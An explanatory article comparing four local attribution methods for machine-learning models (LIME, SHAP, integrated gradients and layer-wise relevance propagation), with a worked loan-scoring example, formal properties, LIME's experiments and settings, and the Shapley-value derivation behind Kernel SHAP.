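# Comparing local explanation methods: LIME, SHAP, integrated gradients and layer-wise relevance propagation

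## What a local explanation is and what each method needs from a model

A local explanation is an account of one output of a trained machine-learning model, such as why it gave a loan application a low score or labelled a photograph "cat". It is usually an attribution, a list of scores showing how much each feature of the input contributed. Four well-known methods produce such lists. LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) fits a simple model to the original model's outputs for inputs close to the one being explained. SHAP (Shapley additive explanations) divides the prediction among the features using a rule from game theory. Integrated gradients (IG) adds up the model's sensitivity to each feature along a line from a reference input to the actual one. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) works only on models built in layers, such as neural networks, and passes the output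 back through those layers to the inputs. Sceptics argue that such a list may not help its reader predict what the model will do when the input changes.

### One refused loan

Suppose a lender's model takes three numbers from an application form and returns a score, and the lender approves anyone who reaches 50. The model is

score = 50 + 0.5 × income − 0.6 × debt − 8 × missed payments

with income in thousands of dollars a year, debt as a percentage of income, and missed payments counted over two years. One applicant earns 40, owes 45% and has missed 2 payments. The score is 50 + 20 − 27 − 16 = 27, and the lender refuses the loan. The average applicant earns 60, owes 30%, has missed half a payment, and scores 58.

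An attribution splits that gap of −31 among the three features. For a linear model whose features vary independently, each feature's share is its weight multiplied by its difference from the average, as Lundberg and Lee (2017) point out in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, the paper that introduced SHAP. Income gets 0.5 × (40 − 60) = −10, debt gets −9 and the missed payments get −12. Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026), in *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, similarly define an attribution as a vector with one entry per feature, each estimating how important that feature was for this prediction. The features may be words in a text, or pixels or patches of neighbouring pixels in an image.

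The average applicant was one possible choice of comparison. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017), which introduced IG, includes this choice in its definition of an attribution, which explains the prediction at an input $x$ relative to a baseline $x'$. The paper argues that people assign blame by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause, and it uses the baseline to represent the cause's absence. A baseline can be a single input, such as an all-black image or a row of zeros, or a set of inputs over which the method averages.

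Changing the baseline can reverse the sign of a feature's score. *Explaining the unique nature of individual gait patterns with deep learning*, which applies LRP to the way people walk, describes a feature's contribution in a linear model as weight times value, with no average subtracted, which amounts to a baseline of zeros. For the loan, this gives income +20, debt −27 and missed payments −16. These sum to −23, the difference between the applicant's score and the 50 that an all-zero form would get. Income now counts in the applicant's favour. Both lists are correct, since earning 40 is worse than earning 60 and better than earning nothing. LRP also has a reference point, though a less visible one. In *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015) measure contributions relative to the state in which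 the classifier is most uncertain, where its output is zero.

Such a list does not necessarily show what would happen if a feature changed. An applicant whose missed payments took 12 points off the score would still not get the loan with a clean record, because the score would rise only to 43. In a linear model, the applicant can work this out by adding the 12 points back. In a model where features interact, the contribution listed for missed payments may not equal the points gained by clearing them. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, therefore separate attribution from causal analysis, which is about how the prediction would change if someone intervened on a feature.

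### Local, post-hoc, and readable by design

All four methods are local and post-hoc, meaning that they explain single decisions and that the user applies them to a finished model without retraining it. *Benchmarking and Survey of Explanation Methods for Black Box Models* (2021) distinguishes local explanations from global ones, which cover the overall logic of a model and hold for any input. A feature can matter globally but not locally, or the reverse, as Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) point out in *Why Should I Trust You?*, the paper that introduced LIME. For example, debt carries weight in every decision the lender makes, yet an applicant who owes exactly the average 30% gets a debt score of zero against the average baseline. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin require only that an explanation match the model's behaviour near the input in question, because a simple explanation that holds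 everywhere is hard to find for a complex model.

The loan formula hardly needs any of this, because anyone can read its weights directly. Lundberg and Lee write that the best explanation of a simple model is the model itself. *Individual Explanations in Machine Learning Models* (2021) gives linear regressions and classification trees as the standard examples of models that are interpretable by design. Ribeiro and colleagues observe, however, that a linear model with hundreds of active features is no easier for a person to understand than a black box. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) discuss the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin's case for using inherently interpretable models instead of post-hoc explanation, and they warn that the claim that a model is inherently interpretable itself needs testing. Their example is attention, the component of many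 language models that gives some words more weight than others. Researchers treated those weights as a built-in explanation until later work cast doubt on it.

### What each method needs to see

Suppose the lender replaces the formula with a neural network, which consists of layers of small units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by its weights, adds them up, and applies a simple non-linear step, such as turning negative totals into zero. The result, called the unit's activation, goes to the next layer. Running the whole computation once, from the application form to the score, is called a forward pass.

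The gradient is a list of slopes, one per feature. Each slope is how fast the score would change if that feature rose by a tiny amount while the others stayed the same. For the loan formula the gradient is (0.5, −0.6, −8) for every applicant. These are the formula's coefficients, and Sundararajan and colleagues describe gradients as the natural counterpart, in a deep network, of a linear model's coefficients. In a network the slopes differ from one applicant to the next. Software computes them with a backward pass, which starts at the score and works back layer by layer, combining the slope of each step with those already computed. A single pass gives the slopes for all the features.

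LIME and the general form of SHAP, which Lundberg and Lee call Kernel SHAP, need only the model's outputs. The user submits altered versions of the application and reads off the scores. Ribeiro and colleagues made this a design requirement because an explainer that treats the model as a black box works on any classifier, including ones not yet built. Outsiders also often get no other access. Casper and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, observe that recent audits of leading AI systems have relied mainly on querying the system. *Explainable Generative AI (GenXAI)* (2024) cautions that a commercial model behind an online interface may return its answer without any probabilities. LIME's definition allows a yes or no in place of a probability, but a lender's "refused" carries much less information than a score of 27. SHAP also needs reference data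 as a baseline and a value function, which is a rule for what the model outputs when some features are absent.

IG needs gradients, so the user must be able to run the model on a chosen input and get the gradients back. It requires no change to the network. *OpenXAI* (2022), a toolkit for comparing explanation methods, lists IG as needing white-box access, meaning access to the model's internals, but not LIME or SHAP. The model's gradients must also be usable. A set of decision trees, for example, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere because its score moves in jumps.

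LRP needs deeper access to the model. Bach and colleagues assume a classifier that breaks down into layers, and their basic rule divides each unit's share of the output among the units that fed it, in proportion to activation times weight. The user therefore needs the weights, the activations and the connections between layers. Like a gradient computation, LRP uses a backward pass, but it propagates shares of the output instead of gradients. Bach and colleagues note that their rule still works when a unit's non-linear step has no derivative, so the three levels of access are not strictly ordered. In practice, though, anyone who has the layers and weights of an ordinary network can also compute its gradients.

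The choice of method depends partly on who wants the explanation. A consumer group that can only fill in the lender's web form can use only LIME and Kernel SHAP, while the team that trained the network can use all four methods.

### Fidelity, plausibility and the missing answer key

Fidelity is how well an explanation reflects what the model computes. Many papers call it faithfulness, and Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026) prefer "correctness" in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?* Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to distinguish strictly between the two. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes for the model's reasoning. A plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome there, since the judge has no reason to doubt it.

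US credit rules show how fidelity and plausibility can diverge. Under Regulation B, a lender that refuses credit must give specific principal reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this to complex models in *Adverse action notification requirements in connection with credit decisions* (2022). The reasons must be the factors the lender "actually considered or scored", even if that makes the explanation less plausible. For example, if the age of the applicant's car was one of the main factors, the lender has to disclose it even when its link to creditworthiness is obscure. The lender need not describe how or why a factor counted, so a ranked list of features is close to the required form. A note in the circular adds that post-hoc explanations only approximate a model and that lenders must be able to validate the approximation. The CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance* records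 that the bureau withdrew the circular on 12 May 2025, though the withdrawal did not by itself amend Regulation B.

The fidelity of an explanation is hard to validate. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge it, because anyone who understood the model well enough to do so would not need the explanation. Knowledge of lending does not help much either. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues distinguish the features that produce an outcome in the world from those that drive the model's prediction. If missed payments lead to defaults but the network relies on postcodes, a high-fidelity explanation will identify the postcode as important, and a loan officer will probably think the explanation is wrong.

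An explanation can also improve users' decisions without reflecting anything about how the model works. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in a text whenever the model is right and random punctuation whenever it is wrong. Users would soon learn from the highlights when to trust the model, and their decisions would improve.

Removing a feature to see how the score changes means putting another value in its place, because a network built for three numbers needs all three. Miró-Nicolau and colleagues point out that the replacement may create an input unlike any real one. *AGOP-IxG* (2026), which proposes a newer attribution method for tabular data, states that the true attribution is unavailable for real tabular data. Both papers therefore use artificial data in which the true attribution is known by construction. Other researchers use indirect measures,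 but *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that these rest on different assumptions, so verdicts on fidelity can vary across tasks and models.

The difficulty would remain even with full knowledge of the model. Suppose the lender adds 10 points only for applicants who have both a steady job and a guarantor. Nothing in the model determines how many of those points to attribute to the job.

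### Five formal properties

Sundararajan and colleagues report that no empirical test they could think of could separate errors caused by the artificial inputs, a badly behaved model and a badly behaved attribution method. They turned instead to properties that any reasonable attribution should have. Here $a_i(f, x, x')$ denotes the score that a method gives feature $i$ when it explains model $f$ at input $x$ against baseline $x'$. Five properties recur in the literature.

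- Completeness: the scores add up to the prediction minus the baseline prediction, $\sum_i a_i(f,x,x') = f(x) - f(x')$. On the loan, −10 − 9 − 12 = 27 − 58. Game theorists call this efficiency, and Lundberg and Lee call their version local accuracy.
- Linearity: for a weighted sum of two models, the scores are the same weighted sum, $a_i(\alpha f + \beta g, x, x') = \alpha\, a_i(f,x,x') + \beta\, a_i(g,x,x')$. If a lender averages two models, and missed payments get −12 in one and −4 in the other, they get −8 in the average.
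- Dummy: if $f$ never depends on feature $i$, then $a_i(f,x,x') = 0$. A telephone number that the form collects and the model does not use scores zero.
- Symmetry: if swapping features $i$ and $j$ never changes the output of $f$, and $x_i = x_j$ and $x'_i = x'_j$, then $a_i(f,x,x') = a_j(f,x,x')$. Against a baseline applicant with neither, the steady job and the guarantor must score the same, and completeness then makes it 5 points each.
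- Implementation invariance: if $f(z) = g(z)$ for every input $z$, then $a_i(f,x,x') = a_i(g,x,x')$. A program that computes 0.5 × income in one step and a program that adds 0.25 × income twice must give income the same score.

Each of these requirements is weak on its own. Attributing all −31 points to income would satisfy completeness for the loan, but it would be absurd. Bach and colleagues likewise acknowledge that many decompositions satisfy LRP's conservation rule, which keeps the total constant from layer to layer, and that some of them are meaningless.

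Implementation invariance is the most debatable of the five because it depends on what an explanation should be faithful to. Sundararajan and colleagues argue that training can produce different weights for the same function just because it started from different random values, and that this difference should not change the explanation. For the refused applicant this seems right, since two networks that give every possible applicant the same score have treated this one identically. But if an explanation should reflect the model's reasoning process, two networks that reach the same scores in different ways might deserve different explanations. Jacovi and Goldberg find that much work on fidelity rules this out by assuming that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. They leave open whether that assumption is sound, but an engineer trying to repair one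 of the networks would have good reason to reject it.

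## LIME: fitting a simple model to the model's answers near one input

LIME fits a small linear model to the original model's outputs and takes the linear model's weights as its attribution. Because it uses only those outputs, it satisfies implementation invariance, apart from random variation in the samples.

### The authors' case for LIME

Ribeiro and colleagues begin with the problem of deciding whether to trust a model. In their first example, a model predicts that a patient has flu, and LIME lists sneezing and headache as evidence for the prediction and the absence of fatigue as evidence against it. A doctor can check that list against her own knowledge of flu, which she can't do with the prediction alone. High accuracy on held-out data (examples kept back from training) is not enough to justify trust, because that data may have the same flaw as the training data. Ribeiro and colleagues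 cite a dataset in which patients' ID numbers correlated heavily with the outcome. A model that relied on the ID would do well in testing and badly on new patients. This flaw is hard to find in the raw data, but a doctor could easily notice it if an explanation listed "patient ID" as evidence.

Working from outside the model also makes the explanation easier to read. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations (LIME)*, an introduction for practitioners, point out that the user can alter an input in units that make sense to people, even if the model uses different ones. Many text models turn words into embeddings, which are long lists of numbers that a reader can't interpret, but LIME can still delete a word and measure how the prediction changes. In one of their examples, an image classifier gives some probability to "pool table" for a photograph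 of a tree frog. LIME highlights the frog's hands and eyes, which look a little like billiard balls on a green background.

LIME works on any classifier, so a user can also use it to compare models of different kinds. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest that someone choosing a system to recommend articles might prefer a less accurate one because it does not rely on signs of clickbait.

"Why Should I Trust You?", the paper that introduced LIME, acknowledges that the units used in an explanation, such as image patches, limit what LIME can explain. If a model labels sepia-toned photographs "retro", no list of patches will reveal the reason, because the tone covers the whole picture. A linear explanation may also fail if the model is highly non-linear even close to the input.

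### The algorithm

1. Divide the input into readable features that can each be on or off. In a text these are the distinct words, and in an image they are patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
2. Create samples by switching off random sets of features.
3. Run the model on every sample and record its output, usually the probability of one class.
4. Give each sample $z$ a weight that falls with its distance $D$ from the original input $x$, using $\pi_x(z) = \exp(-D(x,z)^2/\sigma^2)$. The kernel width $\sigma$ fixes how fast the weight falls.
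5. Select the $K$ features that best account for the outputs.
6. Fit a linear model to those features by weighted least squares, which means choosing the coefficients that make the weighted sum of squared errors as small as possible.

Ribeiro and colleagues present these steps as an approximate solution to one optimisation problem. The explanation of $f$ at $x$ is

$$\xi(x) = \arg\min_{g \in G}\; \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) + \Omega(g), \qquad \mathcal{L}(f, g, \pi_x) = \sum_{z, z'} \pi_x(z)\,\bigl(f(z) - g(z')\bigr)^2 .$$

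Here $G$ is a family of simple models, $z'$ is the list of ones and zeros showing which features are on in sample $z$, and $\Omega$ is a penalty for complexity. The loss $\mathcal{L}$ measures how badly the surrogate $g$ matches the model being explained, with nearby samples counting most. In the paper's experiments, $G$ is the set of linear models, and $\Omega$ is zero for a model with at most $K$ non-zero weights and infinite for any other, which limits the surrogate to $K$ features. Finding the best $K$ features exactly would take too long, so the paper selects them with the lasso, a form of regression that sets many weights to exactly zero, and then refits their weights without the lasso penalty.

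Tabular data needs an extra step, because a number such as income has no natural "off" state. *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME* (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020) describes how the LIME software handles this. The software splits each numeric column into four bins that hold equal shares of the training data, and a feature counts as on if the sample's value lies in the same bin as the original value. To create a sample, it picks a random bin for each column and draws a value from that bin. It treats each column separately, so the samples lose the correlations between columns in the real data.

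For the refused loan applicant, the explanation would list something like "income below 45". Suppose the sampled incomes average 36 inside that bin and 68 outside it. Because the loan formula is linear, the weight is close to the difference between the two groups' average scores, 0.5 × (36 − 68) = −16. Income scored −10 when the baseline was the average applicant. LIME therefore has a baseline too, in this case the other three income bins. Garreau and von Luxburg also show that the explanation depends on the input only through its bins. Applicants earning 20 and 44 would get the same explanation, up to sampling noise, if their other values also shared bins.

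### A worked example with a three-word review

*An Analysis of LIME for Text Data* (Mardaoui and Garreau, 2020) shows that with the software's default distance, a sample's weight depends only on the share of distinct words removed. If $s$ of the $d$ distinct words are removed, the distance is $1 - \sqrt{1 - s/d}$. To compute the weight, the software divides the squared distance by 0.125, which is twice the square of the default width of 0.25.

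With one word of three removed, the distance is 0.18 and the weight is exp(−0.034/0.125) = 0.76. With two removed, the distance is 0.42 and the weight is exp(−0.179/0.125) = 0.24. Five samples might look like this:

| Text given to the model | funny | but | slow | Weight | Probability of "positive" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| funny but slow | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| funny but | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.76 | 0.90 |
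| but slow | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.20 |
| funny slow | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| funny | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.86 |

Say the user wants two words, so $K = 2$. Removing "but" hardly changes the output, so the selection step keeps "funny" and "slow". The samples now fall into three groups, and a linear model with an intercept and two weights can match any three values. The least-squares fit therefore passes through the weighted average of each group:

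- both words present: (1.00 × 0.60 + 0.76 × 0.56) / 1.76 = 0.58
- only "funny" present: (0.76 × 0.90 + 0.24 × 0.86) / 1.00 = 0.89
- only "slow" present: 0.20

The weight for "funny" is 0.58 − 0.20 = +0.38, and the weight for "slow" is 0.58 − 0.89 = −0.31. The intercept is 0.20 + 0.89 − 0.58 = 0.51. These calculations leave out a small penalty on large weights that the software adds to the fit. Mardaoui and Garreau find that the penalty makes almost no difference with thousands of samples, though it would matter a great deal with five.

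Each weight can be read as a forecast of how the probability will change if its word is deleted. Deleting "slow" should raise the probability by about 0.31, and in the table it rises by 0.30. LIME's own software guide, mirrored on uithub, has an example from a real classifier, which gives a newsgroup post a 0.57 probability of being about atheism. LIME gives the header words "Host" and "NNTP" weights of 0.14 and 0.12. Without them the probability should be about 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the guide reports that it is close to that.

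The surrogate may not exactly match the model, even at the original input. Here it returns 0.58 for the full review, while the model returns 0.60. The intercept of 0.51 is the surrogate's estimate for an empty review, which was not one of the five samples. LIME therefore does not guarantee completeness.

The gap can be large when features work only in combination. Garreau and Mardaoui (2021), in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?*, study a detector that outputs 1 if every pixel in a given shape is lit and 0 otherwise. If the shape spreads over $p$ patches, each patch gets a weight of about $1/2^{p-1}$. Two patches get about 1/2 each, which adds up to the output of 1, but three get about 1/4 each, which adds up to only 3/4.

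LIME does better on some of the other formal properties. Garreau and von Luxburg prove that LIME's explanations for tabular data satisfy linearity and give unused features a weight of zero, up to sampling noise, when there are many samples, no limit on the number of features and no penalty. For a linear text model, Mardaoui and Garreau find that a word's weight is roughly the model's coefficient multiplied by the word's value in the input. These results are reassuring, but they concern models simple enough to check by hand and don't show how well the surrogate fits a complex model.

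### The 2016 experiments

The best-known example in the LIME paper is a classifier that sorts newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism. It was right on 94% of held-out posts, but LIME's explanation of one prediction gave weight to "Posting", "Host" and "Re", which come from message headers. "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class, so the classifier had learned a pattern peculiar to that archive.

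Ribeiro and colleagues then tested whether people with no training in machine learning could use such explanations to choose the better of two classifiers. One was the original, and the other was trained on a version of the data with many of the misleading words removed by hand. They collected 819 web pages on each topic to measure how well each classifier generalised.

| Classifier | Accuracy on newsgroup posts | Accuracy on web pages |
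|---|---|---|
| Original | 94.0% | 57.3% |
| Cleaned | 88.6% | 69.0% |

Choosing by accuracy on the newsgroup data would have meant picking the worse classifier. Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, saw both classifiers' explanations side by side for six documents, with six words in each explanation. Each condition had 100 participants. Some saw LIME explanations, and others saw explanations from a cruder "greedy" method, which removes the most influential words until the prediction changes. The documents were chosen either at random or by submodular pick, which selects a few inputs whose explanations together cover as many important features as possible. Participants were best at identifying the better classifier with LIME and submodular pick, but they did well in every condition. The result is therefore stronger evidence for showing people explanations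 than for LIME's way of producing them.

In a second experiment, workers tried to repair the original classifier by marking words that it should ignore. Ten people each saw ten explanations of ten words, and the researchers retrained the classifier once for each person's list. Five new people then repeated the task on each of the ten retrained classifiers, and five more on each of the resulting 50, which produced 250 classifiers in the last round. Average accuracy on the web pages improved, although the workers never saw those pages. Each round took a worker 3.6 minutes on average. With submodular pick, the workers removed an average of 200 words, and at least half of the workers had chosen 174 of these.

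The third experiment used a deliberately bad image classifier. The researchers trained it on 20 photographs in which every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, and it learned to detect snow. They showed 27 graduate students ten of its predictions, including one that labelled a husky in snow as a wolf, first without explanations and then with them.

| | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
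| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |
| Mentioned snow or background as a possible feature | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |

The change is large, but no control group looked at the same pictures twice without explanations, and some students might have noticed the snow on a second look. The authors note that the sample was small.

In tests without human participants, the researchers trained classifiers that used at most ten words for any one review, so they knew which words were important. LIME recovered more than 90% of these words on average.

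In all three human experiments, the flaw was easy to recognise once someone pointed it out. Anyone can see that "Posting" has nothing to do with religion. The experiments do not test whether users would catch a subtler flaw, such as a lender's model putting somewhat too much weight on debt, where the list of features would look sensible.

### The settings a user has to choose

Sarpong and Commey identify the neighbourhood that counts as "local" as the main open choice in LIME, and they want studies to report choices of this kind. In practice, many are software defaults. The documentation for lime, the authors' package, and the analyses by Garreau and his co-authors give these:

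| Setting | Text | Tables | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Samples | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1,000 |
| Feature unit | Distinct word | Column, in four bins | Patch of similar pixels |
| Replacement when off | Word deleted everywhere | Random value from another bin | Patch's average colour |
| Distance | Cosine | Euclidean | Cosine |
| Kernel width | 25 (0.25 on the usual scale) | 0.75 × √(number of columns) | 0.25 |
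| Maximum features, $K$ | 10 | 10 | 100,000, with five patches displayed |
| Penalty on large weights | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The text width looks different only because the code multiplies cosine distances by 100. To select features, the package adds them one at a time if $K$ is six or less; otherwise, it fits a model on all the features and keeps those with the largest weights. The lasso from the original paper is still an option.

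Some of these choices change what the explanation is about. If a classifier depends on word order, the user can treat each occurrence of a word as a separate feature and replace it with a placeholder instead of deleting it. Garreau and Mardaoui warn that an important image patch may score near zero if its replacement looks almost the same, as when a patch of plain sky is replaced with its average color. The kernel width is the hardest setting to justify, and Mardaoui and Garreau know of no principled way to choose it. More samples reduce random variation but require more runs of the model. *Green LIME* (Stadler, Müller and Harman, 2025) notes that many of those runs are wasted because samples far from the input get almost no weight.

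As of May 2025, Ecosyste.ms' *Lime* listed July 2024 as the last change to the original LIME code. Other implementations of LIME use different defaults. Interpreto, a library for language models, uses 100 altered texts, and one from deel-ai uses 150 samples and a kernel width of 45. The R version documented by tidymodels keeps the original's 5,000 samples but measures distance differently. A paper that reports only that it "used LIME" therefore omits much of what a reader needs to reproduce the result.

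### Variants and the problems they address

*Which LIME should I trust?* (Knab, Marton and colleagues, 2025) sorts 48 proposed modifications of LIME by the problems they address. Many address more than one, so the counts below, taken from this classification, add up to more than 48.

| Problem | Variants | Example of a remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Fidelity: the surrogate does not capture the model's behaviour | 23 | LIMEtree fits regression trees instead of a linear model |
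| Stability: repeated runs or small changes give different explanations | 20 | S-LIME estimates how many samples a stable result needs |
| Interpretability: the output is hard to read or does not suit the data | 13 | Anchors gives rules, such as "not bad" indicating a positive review |
| Locality: the samples do not represent the area around the input | 11 | LSLIME samples near the closest decision boundary |
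| Efficiency: explanations take too long | 3 | Attention-LIME uses a language model's attention weights to narrow the search |

Most work on improving LIME has focused on fidelity and stability. The remedies can conflict with one another and with LIME's original aims. A more flexible surrogate may fit better, but it is harder to read than a short list of weights, and Attention-LIME, unlike LIME, cannot be applied to every model. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) proposes a surrogate that combines a neural network with a decision tree, and lists heavier computation as its drawback. *Addressing Explainability of Generative AI using SMILE* (2026) keeps the general scheme but replaces the cosine distance with a statistical measure of the distance between two distributions.

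It is hard to tell which of these variants works best. Knab and colleagues found no public code for about half of the methods, and many of the papers compare their variant only with the original LIME.

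## SHAP: dividing a prediction among features by Shapley values

LIME users have to choose a kernel width, and no principle determines the right one. For SHAP, Lundberg and Lee instead started with conditions that a fair division of a prediction should meet, then looked for a rule that meets them all.

### The case for a single rule

Lundberg and Lee observed that six existing methods all explain a prediction as a starting value plus one number for each feature that is present. The six include LIME, LRP and DeepLIFT, which passes differences from a reference input back through a neural network. The methods differ in how they calculate the numbers.

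Game theorists had long studied the same problem with people in place of features. They asked how to split a sum that several people earn together when what each person adds depends on who else takes part. Lloyd Shapley proved in 1953 that exactly one rule for splitting it satisfies a short list of fairness conditions. If an explanation should satisfy those conditions too, the choice of method need not be arbitrary, and anyone who dislikes the resulting scores has to name the condition they would give up. This would be valuable in a dispute between a lender and a refused applicant, because the lender could not pick whichever method makes its model look best.

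### Averaging over orders

Suppose a model has two features, and a value function gives these outputs:

| Features present | Output |
|---|---|
| None | 0 |
| Feature 1 | 10 |
| Feature 2 | 0 |
| Both | 30 |

We add the features one at a time and credit each with the change it makes to the prediction. If feature 1 comes first, it adds 10 and feature 2 then adds 20. If feature 2 comes first, it adds nothing and feature 1 then adds 30. A feature's Shapley value is its average contribution over the two orders, which is (10 + 30)/2 = 20 for feature 1 and (20 + 0)/2 = 10 for feature 2. The scores sum to 30, as completeness requires.

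For a set $N$ of $d$ features and a value function $v$, the Shapley value of feature $i$ is

$$\phi_i(v) = \frac{1}{d!}\sum_{\pi}\bigl[v(P_i^{\pi}\cup\{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi})\bigr] = \sum_{S\subseteq N\setminus\{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(d-|S|-1)!}{d!}\,\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\bigr].$$

Here $\pi$ runs over all $d!$ orders, and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of features that come before $i$ in order $\pi$. The right-hand form groups the orders in which the same coalition $S$ comes before $i$. There are $|S|!$ ways to arrange the features before $i$ and $(d-|S|-1)!$ ways to arrange those after it.

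Twenty features can form more than a million coalitions, so software usually estimates the Shapley values from a sample of coalitions. For decision trees, however, TreeSHAP computes the values exactly.

### The uniqueness theorem and its missing condition

Shapley's conditions were completeness, symmetry, dummy and linearity. Sarpong and Commey sketch why only one attribution satisfies all four. In a game whose value is 1 if every feature in some set is present and 0 otherwise, features outside the set get 0 by dummy, and features inside it split the 1 equally by symmetry and completeness. Every value function is a weighted sum of such games, so linearity determines its attributions too. The example above is 10 times the game "feature 1 is present" plus 20 times the game "both are present". Feature 1 gets 10 from the first game and half of 20 from the second, for a total of 20, and feature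 2 gets the remaining 10.

Lundberg and Lee used a different list, based on a 1985 theorem by the economist Peyton Young. Their uniqueness theorem states that only one explanation of the additive form has these three properties:

- Local accuracy: another name for completeness.
- Missingness: a feature that is absent from the input being explained scores zero.
- Consistency: if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much as before to every coalition, its score does not fall. In symbols, if $v'(S\cup\{i\})-v'(S) \ge v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)$ for every $S$, then $\phi_i(v') \ge \phi_i(v)$.

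The theorem assumes that one number per feature is an adequate form for an explanation. It also takes as given the mapping from coalitions to model inputs, which determines the value function. The missingness property adds little constraint for an ordinary application form, where every box has an entry.

As stated, the theorem is false, because it also needs symmetry. Lundberg and Lee (2016) included symmetry among their assumptions in *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions*, but called it redundant in the 2017 paper. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, gave a counterexample that adds features in one fixed order instead of averaging over all orders. In the two-feature example, always adding feature 1 first gives scores of 10 and 20. These sum to 30 and also satisfy consistency, since a feature that adds more to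 every coalition also adds more in the chosen order. Van Batenburg (2025), in *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations*, proves a corrected theorem with symmetry restored. He also shows that the formula printed in the 2017 paper does not satisfy local accuracy because of a small error in the weights, which Lundberg and Lee acknowledged in an erratum.

*The uniqueness of SHAP depends on how you handle external information*, a comment on Aaron Fisher's website, proves that any weighted average of the orders satisfies the theorem's three properties. The weights must be equal only if symmetry is also required. In the comment's example, an analyst puts a health worker's chance of having COVID-19 at 0.10 before seeing any evidence and at 0.98 after learning that the worker has a fever, no dry cough and a positive swab. With equal weights, the fever contributes about 0.07. But clinics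 rarely take a swab before checking for fever, and if the swab always comes last, the fever contributes 0.10. Equal weights therefore understate the fever check's value in practice. The case for unequal weights is weaker for a loan form, where all the answers arrive together.

### How Kernel SHAP recovers the values by regression

Kernel SHAP computes Shapley values by fitting a linear model, much as LIME does. Covert and Lee (2020), in *Improving KernelSHAP*, set out the procedure:

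1. Find the two extreme values: $v(\varnothing)$, the model's average output on the reference data, and $v(N)$, its output for the actual input.
2. Choose coalitions between these extremes. With few features, use all of them. With many, draw a random sample.
3. For each coalition $S$, keep the input's own values for the features in $S$, fill in the others from the reference data, and average the model's outputs to get $v(S)$.
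4. Fit a linear model to these values by least squares, with its intercept fixed at $v(\varnothing)$ and its coefficients constrained to sum to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$.
5. Read off the coefficients, which are the scores.

Written as one problem, the fit is

$$\min_{\phi_1,\dots,\phi_d}\ \sum_{0<|S|<d}\mu(S)\Bigl(v(\varnothing)+\sum_{i\in S}\phi_i-v(S)\Bigr)^2 \quad\text{subject to}\quad \sum_{i=1}^{d}\phi_i=v(N)-v(\varnothing),$$

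where the weight $\mu$ is the Shapley kernel,

$$\mu(S)=\frac{d-1}{\binom{d}{|S|}\,|S|\,(d-|S|)} .$$

When the software samples coalitions, it can draw them with probabilities proportional to $\mu$ and then weight each draw equally. If it uses every coalition, the coefficients are exactly the Shapley values. Lundberg and Lee noted that econometricians had found an equivalent formulation earlier. A conference reviewer of their paper called the proof in its supplement incomplete, and van Batenburg's thesis supplies a full one.

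In the two-feature example, both one-feature coalitions have a weight of 1/2. The fit minimises ½(φ₁ − 10)² + ½(φ₂ − 0)² with φ₁ + φ₂ = 30. Replacing φ₂ with 30 − φ₁ puts the minimum at φ₁ = 20, so φ₂ = 10. The linear model gives 20 for feature 1 alone, where the true value is 10, and 10 for feature 2 alone, where the true value is 0. Both errors are 10, so the features share the 20 points of interaction evenly.

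The weighting is the main difference from LIME. LIME's weight falls with distance, so samples with most features switched off count for little. The Shapley kernel depends only on the size of the coalition. It is highest for very small and very large coalitions and lowest in the middle, and it treats a coalition of one feature exactly like a coalition of all but one. With four features, and LIME's default weights for text, the comparison is:

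| Features present | Shapley kernel | LIME weight |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Infinite | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.87 |
| 2 | 0.125 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.14 |
| 0 | Infinite | 0.0003 |

The infinite weights express the constraints in step 4, which force the linear model to match the original model exactly when all features are present and when none are. According to the documentation for Alibi, a software library that includes Kernel SHAP, very small and very large subsets of features get more weight because most of the information about a feature's effect comes from removing that feature alone or removing all the others.

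The choice of weights can change the scores greatly. In the two-feature example, applying LIME's text weights to the four combinations, with each counted once and no penalty, gives scores of about 30 and 20 and an intercept of about −20. The scores add up to 50, although the output rises by only 30 from the empty coalition to the full one. A real LIME run would give different results, because how often it samples each combination also affects the fit. In their 2016 paper, Lundberg and Lee found that switching between the two kernels reversed the direction of some estimated effects for a decision tree with ten features.

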